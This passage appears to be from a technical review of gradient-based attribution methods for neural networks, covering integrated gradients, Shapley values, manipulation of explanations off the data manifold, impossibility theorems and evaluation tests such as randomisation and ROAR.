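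Srinivas and colleagues also suggest why robust training has this effect. A penalty on the gradient's length applies equally in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. It can lose perpendicular sensitivity without making more errors on real images. In experiments on CIFAR-10, strengthening the penalty at first reduced only the perpendicular sensitivity, and the gradients came to look more like a diffusion model's estimate of ∇ log p(x|c). When the penalty was too strong, sensitivity along the surface also fell, as did accuracy and the gradients' resemblance to that estimate. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training works this way.

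The comparison uses ∇ log p(x|c) in place of the gradient of an ideal classifier's probability. The two differ because ∇ log p(x|c) also contains ∇ log p(x), which is the same for every class. The resemblance therefore shows that robust gradients look like images of the class, but not that they isolate what distinguishes it. Srinivas and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, where it carried no information about the digit. Noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, affected the robust network much less than the standard network.

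More recent work tries to obtain similar gradients from diffusion models. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) finds that standard classifiers have unstable, uninformative gradients on noisy images. Denoising the image first makes the gradients more stable, though not as stable as a robust classifier's. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains robust classifiers to match the internal representations of a diffusion model. This shrinks their gradients, mostly in the coarse patterns where sensitivity is greatest. When the classifiers instead matched a network with the same architecture that had been trained to classify noisy images, they became more sensitive to finer patterns and less robust. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to remove noise rather than just from training on noisy images.

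Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest use of the force interpretation in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. Their classifier generates 256×256 ImageNet images by following its own gradient, and it surpasses two strong diffusion models in image quality. During training, they move unrelated images along the gradient towards higher density, and the network learns to distinguish the results from real images. Ordinary adversarial training keeps its classification robust.

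However, this network does not learn the full density. Yin and colleagues show that, in the ideal solution, the implied p(x) is constant over all images that can occur in the data. The force therefore pushes unrealistic images towards realistic ones, but it does not favour common images over rare ones. On those realistic images, each logit equals log p(c|x), so training also removes the freedom to add g there.

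Ordinary adversarial training does not remove the freedom to shift every logit by the same function of the input. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's objection as a reason to guide image generators with robust classifiers, whose gradients it describes as resistant to arbitrary manipulation. Robust training does discourage ripples, because a steep loss makes a classifier easy to attack. But the attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which such a shift does not change, so adding 100x₂ to every logit of a robust classifier would leave it exactly as robust.

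Recognisable gradients also do not show that a network's categories match people's. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those among the inputs a network assigns to a class. The overlap was at about chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests robust networks on images designed to make models disagree. In earlier tests on small images, people had tended to agree with robust networks over standard ones. The new work uses an image generator to keep the test images natural, and concludes that robustness does not ensure agreement with people.

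### Changing gradients off the data manifold

Data determine a network's behaviour only along the data manifold. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that they can freely choose the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold without changing any prediction on the data. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input has D, the gradient can match any chosen heatmap, suitably scaled, with a mean squared error of at most d/D. For images, d is probably much smaller than D, so almost the whole heatmap can be manipulated.

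Their simplest example is a bank that uses gender (1 for men and −1 for women) and income to decide on loans. The logit is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the logit without changing any decision.

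| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Integrated gradients, manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 |

The last row is for a man with an income of 1 and a baseline of zero. The shares still add up to 1, as before, because the manipulated parts cancel in the total. They don't cancel within each share, so gender now looks unimportant. Using a realistic path doesn't prevent this. Every point on the straight line satisfies the tax rule, but each share uses a partial derivative, and changing income alone breaks the rule.

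Anders and colleagues also trained image networks to keep their outputs while producing heatmaps shaped like the number 42. The heatmaps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to this target, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced misleading heatmaps for the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

They fix this by keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data manifold. In the loan example, the projected gradient is about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, which reveals the role of gender again. For images, they had to estimate the manifold from data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. Projected heatmaps were much harder to manipulate, even when the attacker trained against them directly.

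Projection and logit subtraction solve separate problems. Projection cannot remove a shift g that varies along the data manifold, and subtraction cannot remove an off-manifold change that affects only one of the logits.

Methods without gradients are vulnerable too if they query the model on unrealistic inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes models that use a protected feature, such as race, on real data but switch to harmless features on the artificial inputs generated by SHAP and a similar method, LIME. The explanations then attribute the models' predictions to the harmless features.

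### Typical features and deciding features

Even an honest classifier with a perfect density can have logit gradients that say little about its decision. Suppose inputs of class A form a bell curve around (1, 5) and those of class B form one around (−1, 5), both with variance 1 in each direction, and the classes are equally common. Apart from a shared constant, the logits are

f_A = −[(x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − 5)²]/2 and f_B = −[(x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 5)²]/2

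At (0,0), their gradients are (1, 5) and (−1, 5). Both correctly point towards larger x₂, where typical members of either class lie. But the difference between the logits is 2x₁, with gradient (2, 0), so x₂ doesn't affect the choice between the classes. The pattern is the same as in the example with g = 100x₂, except that here nobody has manipulated anything and the shared part is true information about the inputs.

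Cats and dogs both have fur, eyes and ears. If a network's implied density is good, the gradient of its "cat" logit will point towards all of these features, and the heatmap may look convincingly like a cat. The density reading explains this resemblance and why following the gradient can generate pictures of cats. An explanation of why the network answered "cat" instead of "dog" has to start from the difference between the two logits, and dividing that difference among the pixels still requires a baseline and a path.

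## Do these attributions predict what the model will do?

If a gradient acts like a force, increasing a feature with a large positive score should raise the output. For the plain gradient, this is true of small enough changes. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance between x and x + Δ, then

|F(x + Δ) − F(x) − ∇F(x) · Δ| ≤ (M/2)‖Δ‖²

Halving the step halves the predicted change but divides the bound on the error by four. In a ReLU network, the prediction is exact until the step switches a ReLU on or off.

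A feature's share from integrated gradients may not predict how the output changes, even when only that feature is returned to its baseline. For F = x₁x₂ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), each feature's share is 1/2, but setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The table compares this function with two others, using the same baseline.

| Function | Gradient at (1,1) | Integrated gradients | Fall when x₁ = 0 | Fall when x₁ = x₂ = 0 |
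|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (0, 0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The last function works like a logical "or", since either feature alone is enough for an output of 1. It has the same shares as the product, but removing x₁ alone doesn't change its output, so the shares don't determine the effect of removing a feature. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing x₁ in all three rows, because each function is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed. If both features are removed, it predicts a fall of 2 for the product and 0 for the "or", but the true fall is 1 in both cases.

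The effect of removing a feature is the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a copy without that feature. By the gradient theorem, integrating the gradient along any path between the two inputs gives this same difference, so two evaluations of the model are enough to find it. The only remaining choice is what to put in the feature's place. But each removal compares the input with a different altered copy, so the effects of separate removals need not add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input.

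### Removing parts of a language model

Researchers who study language models often remove, or ablate, a component by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. Ablating every component separately takes one run of the model per component. Gradients from a single backward pass can estimate the effects of all these ablations. Replacing an activation a with a₀ should lower the output F by about (a − a₀) ∂F/∂a.

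Several researchers report informally that these estimates, especially integrated ones, come close to the results of real ablations in language models. When Ameisen and colleagues changed individual features in the original model, the effects also mostly agreed with their linear attributions.

The estimates fail where a function saturates, commonly in the softmax inside attention. Suppose a model divides its attention between two words, and one word's score exceeds the other's by s. The higher-scoring word gets weight 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Setting s to 0 makes the two weights equal.

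| Gap s | Attention weight | Fall estimated from the gradient | Actual fall when s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.136 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

The estimate is worst when the model attends almost entirely to one word, which may be the behaviour someone wants to explain. It is less clear how often this matters in large language models.

Integrating the derivative while only s moves from 0 to 10 gives the correct fall, because nothing else changes along this path and the share of s is the whole change in the output. The same happened with the two hidden neurons whose product was the output. Moving each neuron alone gave it a share of 1, which is its correct ablation effect, even though the shares add up to 2 and the output is only 1. Agreement with ablation is therefore good evidence for integrating over one component at a time, but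 it does not support the split that comes from moving all the components together.

Accuracy for single removals also doesn't ensure accuracy when many components are removed at once. On the benchmark of small circuits that Arora and colleagues used, moving activations along a straight line did worse than a plain gradient method.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Many questions about a model concern its behaviour near one input. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may want to know whether the model responds to a feature that should be irrelevant. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at such questions.

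Someone who sees only a model's attributions could use a fixed rule, possibly involving chance, to guess whether the output rises or falls when feature j increases slightly. The rule has one probability of being right for models whose output rises and another for models whose output falls. These two probabilities add up to 1 if the rule is to toss a coin or always give the same answer. Under the theorem's conditions, no rule can guarantee a larger sum.

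An attribution that satisfies completeness does not determine whether a small increase in the feature will raise or lower the output. With baseline 0 and input 2, both x and x(3 − x) rise from 0 to 2, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 2 in both. But at the input, the first function has slope 1 and the second has slope −1. If a rule uses only the attribution and predicts "rises" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the first function and 1 − p for the second, so its average accuracy across the two is one half.

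For integrated gradients, the argument extends to any number of features:

1. Start with any model g, and choose a function h that depends only on feature j, equals 1 at the baseline and equals 0 near the input.
2. Add c times h to the model. Near the input, the output stays exactly the same.
3. By linearity, the shares for c × h are added to those for g. Only feature j affects h, which falls from 1 to 0, so j's share changes by −c and the other shares do not change.
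4. Since c can be any number, j can have any share. Repeating the steps for the other features makes every list of shares compatible with every kind of behaviour near the input.

Adding a single ReLU can change a share without changing the model near the input. For example, adding 5 max(0, 1 − x) to the function x raises its output at the baseline, x = 0, from 0 to 5. The share at x = 2 then falls from 2 to −3, although the output still rises with slope 1 there. The class of models must be rich enough to allow such changes away from the input, a condition neural networks easily meet. SHAP has the same weakness when it averages over other people's data, because changing the model's output for those people alters the shares without altering the model near the applicant.

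This result describes the worst case, and ordinary training may not produce models on which these methods fail so badly. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) therefore claims only that the methods can fail to improve on random guessing.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness and depends only on the model near the input. The gradient is reliable if the model is almost linear over the range of inputs being considered. For larger changes, it can also fail. For example, x(3 − x) has slope 1 at x = 1, but raising x from 1 to 3 lowers the output from 2 to 0.

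Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what a reader can infer from the resulting numbers. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite accurate when they describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

#### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know for what fraction of nearby applicants a small rise in income raises the output. The auditor can draw n such applicants at random and run the model on each of them before and after the rise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the observed fraction is within ε of the true one with probability at least

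1 − 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, 738 applicants are enough for an error of at most 0.05, and 18,445 for an error of at most 0.01, regardless of how many features the model has. Random sampling is much less useful for finding a rare combination of changes that would reverse a decision, which requires a search.

Attributions that vary continuously with the input also cannot always show people how to reverse a decision. Suppose a model accepts someone if x is at least 1 or at most −1, and people can change x by up to 1. Someone at 0.5 has to increase x to be accepted, so the attribution for x should be positive, and someone at −0.5 has to decrease it, so the attribution should be negative. If the attribution varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could still be accepted by changing x, but the attribution would not show which way to change it.

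#### Scores for groups of features

The constructions above use models that behave differently near the input and far from it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions also fail, more surprisingly, for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features.

For the product x₁x₂ at (1,1), removing x₁, removing x₂ and removing both each lower the output by 1. If we predict the effect of a removal by adding the removed features' scores, no pair of scores is correct in all three cases. Setting both scores to 2/3 minimizes the worst-case error, but every prediction is still off by 1/3. For a product of n features, all equal to 1, the minimum worst-case error is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or about 0.82 for ten features.

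Scoring the features as a group solves this problem. If the ten features share a single score of 1, and the output is predicted to fall by 1 when one or more of them are removed, every prediction is correct. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for grouped attributions of this general kind and develops networks that learn their own groups. This approach requires finding groups that match how the model works. The "or" function would also need a different rule, since its output doesn't change until every member of the group is removed.

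### Shapley values as measures of importance

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Part of their argument concerns what it means for a feature to be missing.

A conditional method averages the model's output over realistic values of the missing features, given the known ones. It can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if that feature helps predict one that the model uses. This may help someone find a stand-in for race, but it also makes the result depend on which features are listed. Suppose features A and B produce an output of 1 together and nothing alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now add a feature C that is always equal to B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, so the game becomes the glove game,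 with A as the only left-hand glove. A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. If B is gender and C is a perfect proxy for it, an audit that leaves out C would give gender a score of 1/2 and an audit that includes C would give it 1/6, although the model's decisions are the same.

An interventional method replaces missing features without regard to the known ones. It gives no credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, but it can create impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is always the product of the first two. For a person with values (2, 3, 6), the method keeps the 2 and 3 but replaces the 6 with other people's values. The training data contains no such rows, so the model's output for them is little evidence of what it learned. Integrated gradients has the same problem in this example. Halfway along the line from zero, the values are (1, 1.5, 3),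 but the third value should be 1.5.

Other objections apply even when the features are independent. If a model multiplies several features that each average zero, the average output is zero until every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share whatever its size. An equal split doesn't help someone decide which feature to change.

Kumar and colleagues also give an example in which a feature has a positive share but raising it would lower the score, as with x(3 − x). If the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x has mean 0 and variance 1, a person with x = 1 has a Shapley value of 2, but x = 1 already gives the highest possible score.

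In one study, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP values and still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. A separate experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These findings concern how people use the numbers, so a better path or baseline would not necessarily change them.

### Randomising the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and comparing each new heatmap with the original. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they reached more than 95% accuracy on that training data, which forced the networks to memorise the labels.

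The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and its maps still highlighted plausible parts of the digits when the model had been trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output to that of an edge detector, which produces convincing outlines without a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when pixels were ranked by signed score, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

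The formula explains much of this. Each share is the distance a pixel has moved from the baseline times its average gradient, and randomising the weights affects only the average gradient. If one pixel has moved ten times as far as another and their average gradients are similar in size, its share is about ten times as large in any network. Taking absolute values discards the sign, which comes partly from the network, and leaves a picture that depends heavily on the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the distance factor and found that every tested method that does not modify gradients was sensitive to randomising the weights.

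#### Disputes over the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The usual measure of similarity between two maps includes a factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so they look as dissimilar as possible. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score, and noisy gradients benefit from the same effect.

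Randomisation also leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of sky, no set of weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a correct explanation should give the sky a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry signals around the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer, the class scores often remained correlated with the original ones. In those cases, a correct explanation should also remain similar.

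They also compared the methods by replacing high-scoring regions with blurred copies and measuring how the predicted probability changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. This weakens the case for rejecting a method based on randomisation alone, but it does not show that guided backpropagation is faithful to the model. Blurring the object will usually lower the probability, so a map can do well by locating the object even if it doesn't reflect how the later layers use that object.

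Passing the randomisation test is therefore weak evidence for an attribution method, but failing it is more informative when the network's output has changed a lot and the signed map has not.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Another common test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much accuracy falls. As Sundararajan and colleagues noted, accuracy may fall because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network rather than because they lack important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two causes with RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They replaced the top-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If the removed pixels contained important information, the new network should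 do badly.

Their results for random pixels show how much unfamiliar images can lower accuracy. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet images correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop in the usual test therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed scores, did worse than a single estimate.

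*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. When pixels were ranked by integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them had been removed. Accuracy fell sooner for methods with smoother heatmaps, and smoothing one of the noisier maps improved its result.

In these results, integrated gradients does poorly at finding pixels that a classifier cannot do without. The results are less conclusive about the network being explained, because ROAR tests a new one. A correct heatmap for the classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow. But a new network trained without the snow could learn to use the animals' ears and be just as accurate, so the correct heatmap would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that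 redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They suggest removing pixels in stages to detect when the last redundant feature is gone.

#### A bias towards blurred maps

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version 2026) identifies a more basic problem. The paper first compares two masks that don't depend on the network. One removes scattered pixels at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs.

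| Area removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Lower accuracy counts as a better explanation, so the rectangle scores far better. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can fill in scattered missing pixels but not a large missing region.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before using them to choose pixels. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network works. But it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal. Replacing each pixel's attribution with the highest one nearby improved the score in 74. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the distortions of removal tests, blurring improved the score in 78 comparisons and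 replacement improved it in 76. Many of the improvements were small.

They also prove that a map can get a better score after losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the correct label is the colour of the first. An accurate map highlights whichever pixel the model uses, which for some models is the second. A map that always highlights the first pixel contains no information about the model, but it gets a better average ROAR score because removing that pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

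This bias may explain part of the advantage of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared if their maps have larger connected regions. But Song and colleagues do not show that the whole advantage disappears when the maps are equally smooth. A fairer comparison would blur all the maps by the same amount and include blurred random maps as a control.

### Planting features with a known answer

Tests are easier to interpret if researchers know what the network should be using. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other photograph. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, whereas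 a random network's maps highlighted both photographs.

They did the same with handwritten digits and added shapes. Both methods highlighted whichever of the two the task was to identify. Yona and Greenfeld argue that guided backpropagation failed the earlier randomisation tests partly because ordinary images contain one central object, which even a random network's map will tend to show.

This corrects the strongest reading of the earlier result, that guided backpropagation contains nothing about the trained network. The method could still be insensitive to later layers. Training on two objects can change what the early layers respond to, and a map can reflect that change without reflecting how later layers combine the early layers' signals. The evidence is also mainly example pictures, so it does not measure how often the maps are right.

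Even with planted objects, researchers have to assume that the network learned to use the intended one. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoid this assumption by using the trained network to design the patches. They start with an image of random noise and adjust a small patch until the network responds in a chosen way. To make a "null" patch for class A, they look for one that activates another class but leaves A's score unchanged, whether or not a second patch that activates A is present. An explanation of A's score should then assign no attribution to the null patch.

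For integrated gradients, this expectation needs a qualification. Khakzar and colleagues check the network with each patch fully present or fully absent, but the straight line passes through faint versions of both. Consider

F = x₁ + x₁x₂(1 − x₂)

When each feature is 0 or 1, the output equals x₁, so x₂ is null in their sense and has a Shapley value of 0. But along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), x₁ gets a share of 7/6 and x₂ gets −1/6. This breaks no axiom, because the function depends on x₂ between 0 and 1. A non-zero score for a null patch could therefore be an error, or it could come from images on the path that nobody intended to ask about.

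Another of their tests uses two patches, either of which produces the same output alone as both do together, like the "or" function. They expect a good explanation to give both patches equal credit. Removing either patch alone has no effect, so a method that correctly predicted single removals would give both of them zero. The test therefore favours methods that divide credit over methods that predict the effect of removing one patch.

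### Evaluations of recent models

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a gradient, a share and a removal effect measure different things. But a user given a single heatmap usually cannot tell which of these it shows.

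A gradient can also be useful over only a very small range of inputs. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, studied a regional neural weather model. They computed the gradient of predicted rain around Paris with respect to the wind high in the atmosphere. Adding a little random noise to the wind changed the prediction by only about 1% but visibly moved the bright areas of the gradient map.

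They trace the movement to how networks route signals. Max-pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each group, so a little noise can send it to a neighbouring location. In attention layers, noise can change which locations exchange information. When a model makes a long forecast by feeding its predictions back in as inputs, the displacements can accumulate.

SmoothGrad averages the noisy maps point by point, which blurs features that shift from one map to another. Essafouri and colleagues instead use optimal transport to find a map that lies between them. If one map has a bright spot at position 10 and another has an equal spot at position 14, SmoothGrad produces two spots of half the brightness, while the transport average has a single spot around position 12. They report that their method scored better than gradient-based baselines on faithfulness, robustness and sparsity.

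A sharper map doesn't necessarily predict the model's response better, though. SmoothGrad approximates the gradient of a blurred model, so its two faint spots correctly describe how the average forecast responds. In this example, the transport average highlights a place where neither gradient was large. The transport method also takes absolute values and rescales each map to add up to 1, which discards the direction and size of the response. To see how stronger wind over one area would affect the rain forecast for Paris, a meteorologist can increase the wind there by a realistic amount and run the model again.
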